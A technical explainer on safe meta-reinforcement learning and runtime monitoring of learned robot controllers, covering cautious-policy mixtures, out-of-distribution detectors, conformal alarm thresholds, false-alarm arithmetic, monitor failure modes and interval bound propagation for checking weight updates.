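1. Draw a large number of tasks, and keep a smaller covering set such that nearly every task in the distribution lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one in the set. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any of their rewards, safety signals, starting probabilities or transition probabilities.
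2. For each task in the covering set, compute a near-best policy and record its reward and safety values.
3. Compute one cautious policy $\pi_s$ that satisfies the constraint on every task in the set with a margin $\xi$ to spare, and record its values on each task too.

In deployment, the system picks the policy with the highest recorded reward as its candidate, $\pi_l$. At first it runs only the cautious policy and compares the results with what the records predict for the candidate's task. If they differ by more than chance and the error $\varepsilon$ can explain, it discards the candidate and moves on to the next. The cautious policy's own results can thus rule out a wrong candidate before that candidate has run at all. If the predictions hold up, the system runs the mixture

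$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_l,$$

starting with a small share $\alpha$ for the candidate and raising it as evidence accumulates.

The first share follows from a formula. Write $v_s$ for the recorded safety value of the cautious policy, and $L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ for a factor that limits how far a small difference between tasks can change a policy's value. Then

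$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v_s - 2\varepsilon(L+2)}{v_s - 2\varepsilon(L+2) + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}}.$$

If the discount factor is 0.9, the margin is 1 and the error is 0.00065 (almost the largest the theorem allows with that margin), then $L = 190$, the numerator is $1 - 2 \times 0.00065 \times 192 = 0.7504$, and the share is $0.7504 / 20.7504$, or about 0.036. The share is this small because the system must allow for a candidate with the worst possible safety value, −10. Even with that candidate, $0.964 \times 1 + 0.036 \times (-10)$ is about 0.6, so the mixture satisfies the constraint.

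However, the system draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, rather than blending the two policies' actions. With a share of 0.036, the candidate has full control in about one episode in 28. If the candidate is dangerous on this task, the cautious policy offers no protection during those episodes, so the mixture is safe only on average. That may be acceptable for a thermostat, but a drone flying over people would need additional safeguards.

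#### The guarantee and its price

The theorem states that every mixture the system runs satisfies the constraint, and that the final policy is close to the best safe one, with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C$. Here $\delta$ is a failure probability that the developer sets, and $C$ is the smallest number of tasks whose $\varepsilon$-neighbourhoods cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the distribution. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples that the system needs on the new task grows as

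$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted shortfall in reward, and $C$ counts tasks at a finer distance, $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. The best comparable method without meta-training replaces $C$ with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and has a sixth power in place of the fifth. Meta-training therefore helps most when a few tasks cover the distribution. If tasks vary evenly along many dimensions, $C$ explodes and the benefit disappears.

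Ni and Kamgarpour also proved a matching lower bound. They constructed task distributions on which every algorithm needs at least this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, even if it can query any state and action without having to reach that state first. For those distributions, a better algorithm cannot avoid the extra samples that a small margin requires, and halving $\xi$ at least quadruples the number of samples.

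The constants are very demanding if taken literally. Suppose ten tasks cover the distribution and the developer wants 95% confidence, which requires $\delta$ to be about 0.001. The first training batch is then $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$, or about 48 million simulated tasks. In a deployment planned for a million episodes, with the discount and margin from above, the system would run the cautious policy about 71,000 times before first running the candidate. Later updates would raise the candidate's share towards a limit of $1 - (4L+9)\varepsilon/v_s$, which is about 0.5 at an error of 0.00065. A 95% share would require an error ten times smaller. (The printed formula for how fast the share grows seems to be missing a factor of $\varepsilon$, which anyone implementing the method should check.) Looser settings may work well in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

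The theorem also requires a policy that is safe, with a margin, on every task in the family. For the parcel robot, standing still on the pavement might be such a policy. For an aircraft with an unknown fault, no single way of flying may be safe for every fault in the family, in which case the method cannot start.

#### The gridworld test

In the experiment, a robot has to reach a goal on a 7 by 7 grid while limiting its time in red cells. Each task has a different level of noise, which sometimes replaces the intended move with a random one. The best route at low noise is a shortcut between two columns that contain red cells, but at high noise the robot does better to go around the edge. The researchers drew the noise levels from a narrow bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5, and obtained the cautious policy by solving the noisiest task.

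Ni and Kamgarpour compared four algorithms on ten test tasks, starting each from the same cautious policy. All four satisfied the constraint throughout, but their own algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the other three.

This supports the claim about speed, but it is an easy case for safety. Tasks differ in a single number, and a policy that is safe at the highest noise is safe at all lower levels, so a cautious policy can be found without searching over tasks. "Safe" also means safe on average here. Each visit to a red cell has a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost may not exceed 1.5. A single visit within the first 18 moves exceeds that limit, but a policy that visits one red cell at move 5 in a quarter of its episodes, and none in the others, meets it, because $0.25 \times 10 \times 0.9^5$ is just under 1.5.

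### Constraining each adapted policy

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) use meta-training to produce a starting policy that satisfies the constraint on every task. Each adaptation step then multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that rises with the action's reward advantage and falls with its cost advantage. An action's advantage is how far its reward or cost exceeds the policy's average. A closed-form formula gives the new policy without a long inner search. If the starting policy is safe for the task, the new one is too, and it earns at least as much reward. Every policy produced by repeating this step meets the limit on expected cost by itself, so the system doesn't have to draw between a cautious policy and a possibly dangerous one.

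Developers can choose how strictly to apply the constraint during training. With no tolerance, every adapted policy stays within the limit, but the proof compares its reward only with that of a policy that keeps an extra safety margin. With the full tolerance, the proof compares its reward with that of the best safe policy, but the cost may exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the task distribution and contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. When the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, that factor is 100, so a policy with near-optimal reward may be allowed to exceed the limit by a large amount.

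Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated benchmarks, three in walking or running and three in collision avoidance, and report up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing than other methods. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the safety guarantee assumes the system knows the new task. A real system has to estimate the advantages from a limited number of episodes, and an error in the estimated cost can allow an unsafe step. The limit still applies to the average episode, so a policy that meets it can pass through dangerous states.

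### Safety at every state

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, require the system to stay safe in every state it visits. Instead of an average cost, they compute the probability that the system never enters an unsafe state.

That probability depends on what the system knows. Imagine the parcel robot on a pavement that is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1. If full speed is safe only on a dry surface, driving off at full speed is safe with probability 0.9. Suppose the robot first brakes gently, which is safe on both surfaces, and learns that the pavement is dry. The same action from the same spot is now safe with probability 1. Li and colleagues therefore define safety over an information state $s = (x,b)$, which combines the physical state $x$ with the belief $b$, a probability for each possible task. Let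 $g(s)$ be 1 if the present state is safe and 0 if it isn't. The best achievable probability of staying safe forever after action $u$ then satisfies

$$Q^*(s,u) = g(s)\sum_{o} O(o \mid s,u)\,V^*(s'_o), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_u Q^*(s,u),$$

where $O(o \mid s,u)$ is the probability of observing $o$ next, and $s'_o$ contains the new physical state and the belief updated by Bayes' rule. In words, an action is as safe as the situations it leads to, weighted by how likely they are. A gentle test brake scores well because it leads to situations in which the robot knows what it can do.

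Applying this equation repeatedly may not lead to a unique answer, so the researchers add a safety discount $\gamma_h$. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe in an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. They prove that the discounted equation has a unique solution, and that the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches its true value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. When $\gamma_h$ is below 1, the discounted value can still overstate safety if an accident happens many steps later. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an action that leads to a certain accident after 500 steps has a discounted value of 0.993.

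#### What the networks do in place of exact beliefs

The theorems assume exact beliefs and finite sets of tasks and actions. Computing the exact belief is usually impossible for a realistic robot, so the practical algorithm, ISDAC, replaces it with a PEARL-style inference network. One pair of networks learns to earn reward, and another learns to estimate safety and choose the safest action. If the safety estimate for a proposed action falls below a threshold, a simple safety filter substitutes the safest action. During deployment, all weights stay fixed and only the inferred task changes.

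None of the proofs carry over to these networks, and approximation error is only part of the reason. The safety network receives one sample of $z$ drawn from the belief, rather than the full belief. On the half-known pavement, about nine samples in ten would describe a dry surface, and the filter could then approve full speed without direct information about the remaining uncertainty. VariBAD's policy does receive that uncertainty, so a version of ISDAC built on VariBAD might follow the theory more closely.

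Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two benchmarks using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The first has two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with a speed limit of 6.0. The second has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with a target speed between 0 and 3. Its speed limit is 1.5, so about half the tasks reward the robot for breaking the limit. They compared ISDAC with PEARL and a version of PEARL with a constraint on expected cost, training each method three times.

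PEARL earned high rewards but severely violated the limit. The constrained version violated it less often, though still well above zero. ISDAC kept violations close to zero with competitive reward, and on slow targets it did about as well as PEARL. These results support constraining every state, particularly the comparison with a baseline that shares ISDAC's hyperparameter settings. The researchers left out the methods of Xu and Zhu and two similar groups because they couldn't get them to perform satisfactorily within the same amount of experience, so the experiment doesn't show how ISDAC compares with the methods closest to it.

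The experiments also cover less than the theory does. Within each benchmark, the tasks differ only in their rewards. The robot's body, the ground and the speed limit are always the same, so a state that is safe in one task is safe in all of them, and the system doesn't need to identify the task to stay safe. A test of the central idea would vary something that changes the danger, such as ground friction or the weight of a load.

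### When the new task is not among the training tasks

All of these guarantees, and the speed of adaptation, depend on the new task coming from the task distribution used in training. The learners in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* were near-ideal only for the probabilities they trained on, which may be wrong in the real world.

Rare tasks are a problem even inside the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour's covering set may leave out tasks with a total probability of up to $\delta$, and failures on those tasks are permitted under the theorem. If a dangerous crosswind occurs on one flight in 2,000, a covering set with $\delta = 0.001$ can omit it. Developers should therefore consider the severity of each condition when they choose training probabilities, rather than simply copying the frequencies they expect in service.

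Even a task slightly outside the distribution can exhaust the safety margin. A policy's safety value can change by up to $L$ times the distance between two tasks, so with $L = 190$ and a margin of 1, the proof's guarantee can fail at a distance of about 0.005. Changing the chance of slipping by half a percentage point can create that much distance. This is the worst case, and the cautious policy will often stay safe under much larger changes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The comparison with recorded values may also reject every candidate. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm doesn't specify what to do then, and they leave changes in the distribution to future work. An implementer could treat the lack of candidates as an alarm and stop the robot.

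MAML has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks because it can keep taking gradient steps, as any ordinary learner can. However, this takes more episodes, and MAML runs an unsuitable policy in each of them. PEARL's estimate of the task can be wrong yet have little uncertainty. Its inference network multiplies one Gaussian per transition, and the product narrows with every factor, whether or not any training task resembles the current one. A hundred equally informative transitions shrink the standard deviation to a tenth of what one transition gives.

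Some newer methods make weaker assumptions about the tasks. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) assumes that each task affects which one comes next, as the weather in one hour affects the weather in the next, and updates the starting policy between tasks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses tasks outside the training distribution while keeping the weights frozen and limiting expected cost. Its method aims to promote safe adaptation rather than guarantee it.

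The simplest remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks, but this has drawbacks in every method with a proof. Covering three independent properties at a resolution of 1% of their range takes about a million tasks, and covering six takes about a trillion. The cautious policy must also be safe on all of these tasks, so it becomes slower and more conservative, and there may be no policy that is safe on all of them.

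The system can only choose among the tasks in its training range, however wide that range is. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each task by how well that task explains the latest observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A belief that starts at zero stays at zero, so a separate monitor has to detect when none of the known tasks fits. For example, the parcel robot might have trained only on grey, white and yellow pavement edges. If red paint looks slightly more like yellow than grey or white, each new image of a red edge strengthens the belief in yellow. The robot soon becomes nearly certain that the edge is yellow and applies the safety figures for yellow edges.

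## Building monitors that detect when the system's knowledge no longer applies

The parcel robot needs a monitor to detect that red paint is not yellow. A monitor is a program that measures some property of the running system and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a threshold.

Some monitors check whether the input is unlike the training data, others check whether the system is doing its job worse than before, and others predict whether it will break a safety limit in the next few seconds. Their results can easily conflict. A robot may drive well over unfamiliar paving, but steer badly on a familiar street because a wheel is worn.

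Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, showed that a system can behave in unfamiliar ways and still be safe. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements became very unlike those in training, yet the network still kept the pole well within safe limits. A monitor that stopped the cart at every unfamiliar movement would have stopped it many times unnecessarily.

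### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call data that deviate from the training distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) presents ODiSAR, a detector for the monitor and analyse steps of the MAPLE-K cycle. It uses a digital twin, a software model of the robot that receives the robot's latest readings during operation.

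1. A neural network takes the robot's recent states, such as speed and rate of turn, and forecasts the states to come.
2. A small extra network tries to reproduce that forecast. Both networks have learned from normal operation, so the copy is accurate for ordinary forecasts and poor for strange ones. The gap between forecast and copy is the reconstruction error.
3. The twin repeats the forecast several times, each time with random parts of the network switched off. The spread of the results is its measure of uncertainty.
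4. ODiSAR compares both numbers with thresholds from normal data. A high reconstruction error marks the forecast as OOD, and the spread marks it as confident or uncertain.
5. For each OOD forecast, it lists the three states with the largest errors, so that an engineer or the planning software can look for the cause.

The main test used a ferry in a professional ship simulator. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with extra wind, waves and current between minutes 7 and 14. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the disturbed periods, ODiSAR raised false alarms in 4.9% of the normal periods. Its F1 score was 94%, against 64% for a detector that used only the forecasting error. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real events that trigger an alarm. When ODiSAR was trained only on random manoeuvres, its F1 score was still 90%, which suggests that it can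 handle manoeuvres it has not seen.

ODiSAR's advantage was much smaller for a simulated office robot with 80 seconds of noise in its position readings, where it scored 89% and the simpler detector scored 84%. Isaku and colleagues tried to collect data from a real robot, but found it difficult and potentially unsafe to create faults on purpose, so all the evidence comes from simulation.

The design also misses forecasts that look ordinary but are wrong, because the reconstruction error compares a forecast with a reconstruction of itself, not with the robot's actual movement. Comparing the forecast with that movement would expose the error, but only after the robot has moved.

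### Falling performance

A worn tyre changes how a car handles but not the images from its camera. The metacognitive framework in *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* addresses this kind of problem by estimating how much safety margin the controller will keep. If the estimated margin is too small, the framework's upper layer changes how heavily each kind of error counts in the steering controller's reward.

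The framework expresses each requirement as a margin that is positive when the system meets it. For "stay within 1 m of the target line", the margin is 1 minus the distance from the line. One more requirement covers reaching the target, so a car that stays safe by going nowhere also does badly. Write $\xi$ for the smallest of these margins. As long as every margin is positive, the fitness of state $x_t$ is

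$$f(x_t)=\int_t^{\infty} e^{-a(\tau-t)}\;2\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\xi(\tau)}\right)d\tau,$$

where $a$ determines how quickly later moments lose weight. (The framework uses a smooth approximation of $\xi$.) Despite the name, a higher value means more danger. A margin of 1 adds to the total at a rate of 1.4, a margin of 0.1 at 4.8, and a margin of 0.01 at 9.2. A violation makes the total infinite.

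This integral extends over an infinite time, so it can't be measured directly. Instead, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty, learns the fitness of each state from recorded driving. If the estimates are right, the current fitness equals the penalty over the next short interval plus the fitness at the end of that interval. The surprise signal is the difference between the two sides of this equation.

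The upper layer intervenes only if the average surprise exceeds a threshold and the fitness function has moved too far from every function in a library of known safe ones. It then searches for new reward weights close to the old ones and tests only those it predicts with high confidence to be safe.

In the simulation, a car changed lanes at 16 m/s, and its handling changed 4 seconds into the run. With fixed weights, the car weaved and left its lane while the estimated danger rose. Retuning raised the weight on sideways position from 10 to 96 and lowered the weights on the other three states from 10 to between 1 and 1.5. The paper reports that the car then changed lanes without violating the constraint.

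This single scenario shows at most that the idea can work. The target line jumps 2 m sideways instantly, so no car could stay within 1 m of it throughout, and the result can only apply once the car has caught up. The framework also assumes that some choice of weights is safe in every situation, which would be false on a road too icy to steer on.

Implementers should also check the sign of the surprise signal, because as printed it becomes negative when driving is more dangerous than expected, while the alarm requires a large positive value. Using the signal's absolute value would fix this.

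### Approaching safety limits

A monitor can also forecast the safety margin directly. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for aircraft taxiing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline from camera images, and a simple controller steers by that estimate. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the line, so the safety metric is

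$$y_t = |d_t| - 5,$$

where $d_t$ is the true distance in metres. A value of zero or more is a violation. A separate requirement limits the heading error to 5 degrees.

Every second, the monitor uses the last nine seconds of the metric and the network's outputs, along with conditions such as cloud cover, to forecast the metric for the next three seconds. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The forecast is a probability distribution, and the developer chooses which quantile in its dangerous tail the monitor checks. At the 0.995 quantile, the true metric should exceed the checked value only once in 200 forecasts. The monitor raises an alarm if that value reaches zero at any point in the three seconds. It needs no access to the network's weights or training data, which suits a manufacturer that buys the network from a supplier.

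In 1,996 simulated taxi runs, the best of four forecasting models produced these results:

| Requirement | Quantile | Violations predicted | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline | 0.5 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance from centreline | 0.995 | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Heading | 0.5 | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading | 0.995 | 93.2% | 30.8% |

The table shows that with the higher, more cautious quantile, the monitor catches nearly all heading violations, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false.

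The distance results probably overstate how well the monitor predicts violations. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one, so many of the "predicted" violations must already have been under way. Sharifi and colleagues also trained the monitor on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last fifth, so the results don't show how well it would work in new conditions. The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the true distance, for example from satellite positioning.

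Later work has tried to keep such forecasts accurate when conditions change. Lin and colleagues save the cases their forecasts got badly wrong and train an additional forecasting model on them, while keeping their earlier models for familiar conditions. They tested this on a simulated small racing car that had lost 5 of its 21 laser distance readings. The monitor predicted 94% of collisions, up from 56%, and its alarms came an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible 5. However, precision fell from 92% to 76%. The monitor also received error-free data on the car's position and every obstacle, which no real car has.

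*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the risk of a particular action before the robot carries it out. This helps a robot choose between actions, since one may be dangerous and another safe in the same place. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) is a proof of concept for warning test pilots before a violation.

No forecast can use information that the sensors don't provide. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) compares real monitors with an ideal one and calls a monitor "cautious" if it never rates the risk lower than the ideal monitor does. But even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because it receives only observations, not the true state. If the robot's camera can't distinguish wet pavement from ice, a cautious monitor may still underestimate the danger on ice.

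### Setting the alarm threshold

ODiSAR sets each threshold at the average score in normal operation plus a chosen number of standard deviations, typically three. With three, about 0.13% of normal cases exceed the threshold if the scores follow a bell curve, but up to 10% can if they don't.

Conformal prediction avoids assuming any particular shape. Suppose a developer runs the robot normally $n$ times and records the monitor's highest score in each run. To limit false alarms to a fraction $\alpha$ of runs, the developer sorts the scores and takes as the threshold $\tau$ the one in position

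$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(S_{n+1}>\tau)\le\alpha$$

for the highest score $S_{n+1}$ in the next normal run. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the new run is just like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five places trigger an alarm. Limiting false alarms to 0.1% takes at least 999 runs.

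Engineers use several versions of this calculation. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold vary over the course of a task, because a robot's scores also rise and fall when it succeeds. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because its tasks vary too much in length. It also raises an alarm if either of two detectors does, so if each detector is limited to false alarms in 5% of runs, together they may give false alarms in 10%.

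A threshold set from successful runs limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random numbers would meet the same false-alarm limit. Measuring the detection rate requires tests in which the system fails.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could be shuffled without changing their joint probabilities. This assumption fails when the system encounters a new kind of street. It also fails when the learner is updated, because the old scores came from the previous controller.

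*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies robust conformal prediction to monitoring. This method tolerates a limited shift away from the calibration data, but the developer has to know a limit on that shift in advance. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the estimated shift exceeded the permitted shift in every setting.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the working error level $\delta_t$ after every step:

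$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the forecast missed by more than its allowance and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\delta_t$, which widens the allowance for later forecasts. Over $T$ steps, the average error rate then differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\delta_1,1-\delta_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

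Lin and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, so the bound is $181/T$. Their small car drove for at most 200 steps per run, and at 200 steps the bound is 0.905, which allows an error at every step. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps. The bound also covers only the average, so errors may cluster in the most dangerous places, and the plots do show sudden drops at places such as sharp corners.

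### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. If $p$ is the share of periods with a real hazard, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

With ODiSAR's figures for the ferry, 95% detection and 4.9% false alarms, most alarms would be false if hazards were rare. If one period in 1,000 were hazardous, 100,000 periods would include 100 hazardous ones, and 95 of those would trigger an alarm. The other 99,900 would produce about 4,895 false alarms, so only 1.9% of alarms would be real. In the simulator, where the disturbance lasted 7 minutes out of 20, the same rates would make 91% of alarms real.

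A robot that checks once a minute for eight hours would have about 23 false alarms a day. Its operators would probably soon ignore them, or raise the threshold until the monitor was useless. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about fifty times lower, at roughly 0.1%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If errors in successive periods were independent, the share of alarms that are real would rise to 27%, and the detection rate would fall to 90%. But a puddle that confuses the detector in one period will probably confuse it in the next, so the gain will be smaller, and waiting uses up time the robot may need for stopping. Developers should therefore report the expected number of false alarms per day in service alongside the detection rate.

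### Predicting success at a task

A robot that could predict its own success might decline a delivery it was likely to fail. Its predictions are well calibrated if they match how often it succeeds, so that about 90% of the tasks with a predicted success rate of 90% do succeed. Poorly calibrated predictions can still rank tasks correctly, as when a robot predicts 90% for easy deliveries and 80% for hard ones, but only 30% of the hard ones succeed.

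*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied failure prediction for robot arms that follow written instructions. A small network, or probe, reads the internal activations of the model that controls the arm and estimates at each moment whether the attempt will fail. An earlier method, SAFE, trained and calibrated such a probe under ordinary conditions. *SAFECAST* added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions.

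The researchers tested two control models on a real arm. F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the first and from 0.75 to 0.81 for the second, which supports training on varied conditions. But predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the probe did worse than a constant guess for the first model. The scores are averages over nine thresholds, and a well-chosen threshold might do better. Neither F1 nor the ranking measure they also report tests whether outcomes given a 90% probability occur 90% of the time.

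Uncertainty estimates also gave mixed results. ODiSAR marked most of its OOD forecasts for the ferry as uncertain but none of those for the office robot, even though its detection was weaker there. Isaku and colleagues suspect that the robot's digital twin was overconfident.

A parcel robot has to predict whether a delivery will succeed before it leaves the depot, but the probe assesses an attempt that has already begun. The robot's developer can test these predictions by recording each one with the delivery's outcome, then grouping the deliveries by predicted success rate. Of 200 deliveries with a predicted success rate of 90%, about 180 should succeed. If only 150 do, the predictions in that group are 15 percentage points too high. Updating the robot makes this record out of date, so the developer has to start a new one for each version.

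### How monitors fail

Any monitor that relies on the learner's own confidence will miss errors the learner makes confidently. In these cases, the learner reports low uncertainty but its measured errors are large, which the developer can discover only with an independent measurement, such as a satellite position or a later inspection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this problem with a two-part monitor called Sentinel. The first part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other. A robot that stalls or drifts steadily off course passes that check because its plans are consistent, so the second part uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing.

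A monitor trained on the same data as the learner can have the same gaps. Suppose the edge detector fails on 1% of streets and the monitor misses 5% of failures in testing. If the two were independent, undetected failures would occur on 0.05% of streets. But if half of the detector's failures occur on streets with red paint, which neither was trained on, and the monitor misses all of those failures, the rate is at least 0.5%. Tests on data from the same source won't reveal the higher rate.

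Rao and Advani describe a small text model trained on too few stories. Its loss on the training stories fell to 0.118, which looked excellent, while its loss on unseen stories rose to 1.971. A monitor needs data that the learner never trains on, and preferably a different sensor or a physical model too. Developers can also withhold a few whole conditions, such as one paint colour, from both the learner and the monitor to see whether both fail on them.

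The monitor's baseline can drift as the learner changes. Rajaprakash and colleagues kept the control model fixed in their experiments. If it had learned, the same activations might have changed meaning, and the probe's risk estimates could have become wrong without any fault in the probe. The developer may notice a jump in the alarm rate right after an update. To catch subtler changes, they can replay a fixed set of recorded safe and unsafe runs after each update and check that the monitor still separates them.

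Constant recalibration has the opposite problem of making slow decline look normal. If the robot's distance from the pavement edge shrinks by 1 cm a week, a monitor that compares each week only with the last will never detect a large change, even as a 30 cm margin disappears in 30 weeks. The adaptive conformal rule can also relax in calm periods. With Lin and colleagues' settings, 500 steps without a miss raise the working error level from 0.1 to 0.35, and reversing that takes 56 misses in a row. Developers can prevent this by setting fixed limits on how far the threshold may move and keeping an alarm that never adapts, such as one for a minimum distance of 15 cm.

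Finally, adaptation can hide a fault until the system can no longer compensate for it. This is an old worry in aviation, where adaptive flight controls contributed to the 1967 crash of the X-15 research aircraft. For example, a drone might need 60% of its maximum motor command to hover, and its motors might lose one percentage point of their original thrust on every flight. The controller compensates by raising the command, so the drone holds its height for 40 flights and a monitor of height error gives no warning. By then the command has reached 100%, and on the next flight the drone sinks.

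The fault shows in what the controller has to do to keep performance steady. An alarm set at 80% of the maximum command would have gone off on flight 25, with 15 flights to spare. In the lane-change simulation, the equivalent sign was a jump in the position weight from 10 to 96. The developer should therefore monitor the size and direction of every adaptation, as well as the remaining control effort. Regularly testing the drone with adaptation switched off, in a place where a failure does no harm, is an even more direct check, because the original settings will no longer hold a worn drone at its height.

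## Checking an update before it takes effect

Suppose the parcel robot's monitor has detected the red edges and the robot has trained a new set of weights on its images of them, but it is still steering with the old weights. The update check determines whether the robot may switch to the new ones. The "legitimate" step in the MAPLE-K cycle performs this check.

The developer will naturally test the new weights on painted streets. But the robot uses the same weights to handle painted and grey edges, so the update may have made it worse at grey ones. The training score won't show this if the new data contain no grey edges. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. A robot can lose safe behaviour, such as braking at a kerb, in the same way.

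Developers have three main ways to check an update:

| Check | Cost | Delay for each update | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new version in simulation | Thousands of runs for each update | Hours, or less with more computers | Rare failures, and anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Verify the new network formally | A proof search for each update, which may fail | Seconds to minutes for small controllers | Anything missing from the mathematical model |
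| Certify a region of weights beforehand | One calculation in advance | Almost none | Safety on the new task |

### Testing in simulation

A developer can test a network of any size in simulation because this only requires running the network. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that industry widely uses sampling-based checks for this reason, although they cannot give a formal guarantee.

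If a new version passes $n$ independent simulated runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one delivery in 10,000 fails therefore takes about 30,000 runs. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of simulated driving, or ten hours on 100 computers running at real-time speed. A good update can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

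The developer should run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and look for any that only the new one fails. If each version fails 10 of 10,000 scenarios but they have no failures in common, the totals are equal even though the update introduced 10 new failures.

The statistical limit applies only if the simulated streets resemble the real ones and appear in the test about as often as the robot would encounter them. That is doubtful here, because the robot is learning about a condition that its developer did not foresee. The developer can use the robot's own images to add red paint to the simulator, but the learner trained on the same images, so the test may miss anything those images don't show.

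### Bounding a network's output

A proof has to cover infinitely many cases, so they can't be checked one by one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them all at once by replacing each number in a network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. It works the same way whether the inputs or the weights vary.

Take a tiny network that decides whether the robot brakes. It reads one number $x$ and computes

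$$h_1=\max(0,w_1x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,w_2x),\qquad y=v_1h_1+v_2h_2,$$

and the robot brakes if $y$ is positive. (The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is a ReLU, and a neuron that uses it is active when its input is positive.) Let the weights be $w_1=1$, $w_2=0.5$, $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$. At $x=2$ the neurons give 2 and 1, so $y=1$ and the robot brakes.

Now suppose that the reading may be anything from 1.9 to 2.1. Then $h_1$ lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and $h_2$ between 0.95 and 1.05, so $y$ lies between $1.9-1.05=0.85$ and $2.1-0.95=1.15$. This single calculation shows that the robot brakes at every reading in the range. The true range of $y$ is narrower, from 0.95 to 1.05, because $y$ is $x/2$ here. IBP gives a wider range because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same $x$. Its bounds are always valid, but this kind of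 error tends to build up from layer to layer.

To check updates, the developer fixes the input at $x=2$ and lets the weights vary. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the calculation is:

1. $w_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so $h_1$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. $w_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. $v_1h_1$ lies between $0.9\times1.8=1.62$ and $1.1\times2.2=2.42$.
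4. $v_2h_2$ lies between $-1.1\times1.2=-1.32$ and $-0.9\times0.8=-0.72$.
5. $y$ lies between 0.30 and 1.70.

Every network in this box of weights brakes at $x=2$. If the weights may move by up to 0.2, the lower bound drops to −0.40 and the certificate fails. For a movement of up to $r$, the lower bound is $1-7r$, so the certificate holds for $r<1/7$.

### Verifying the new network

A verifier can tighten loose bounds by splitting the problem. It might halve the range of inputs, or treat a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. This method, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. A network with $R$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^R$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so the choice of which neuron to split first matters a great deal.

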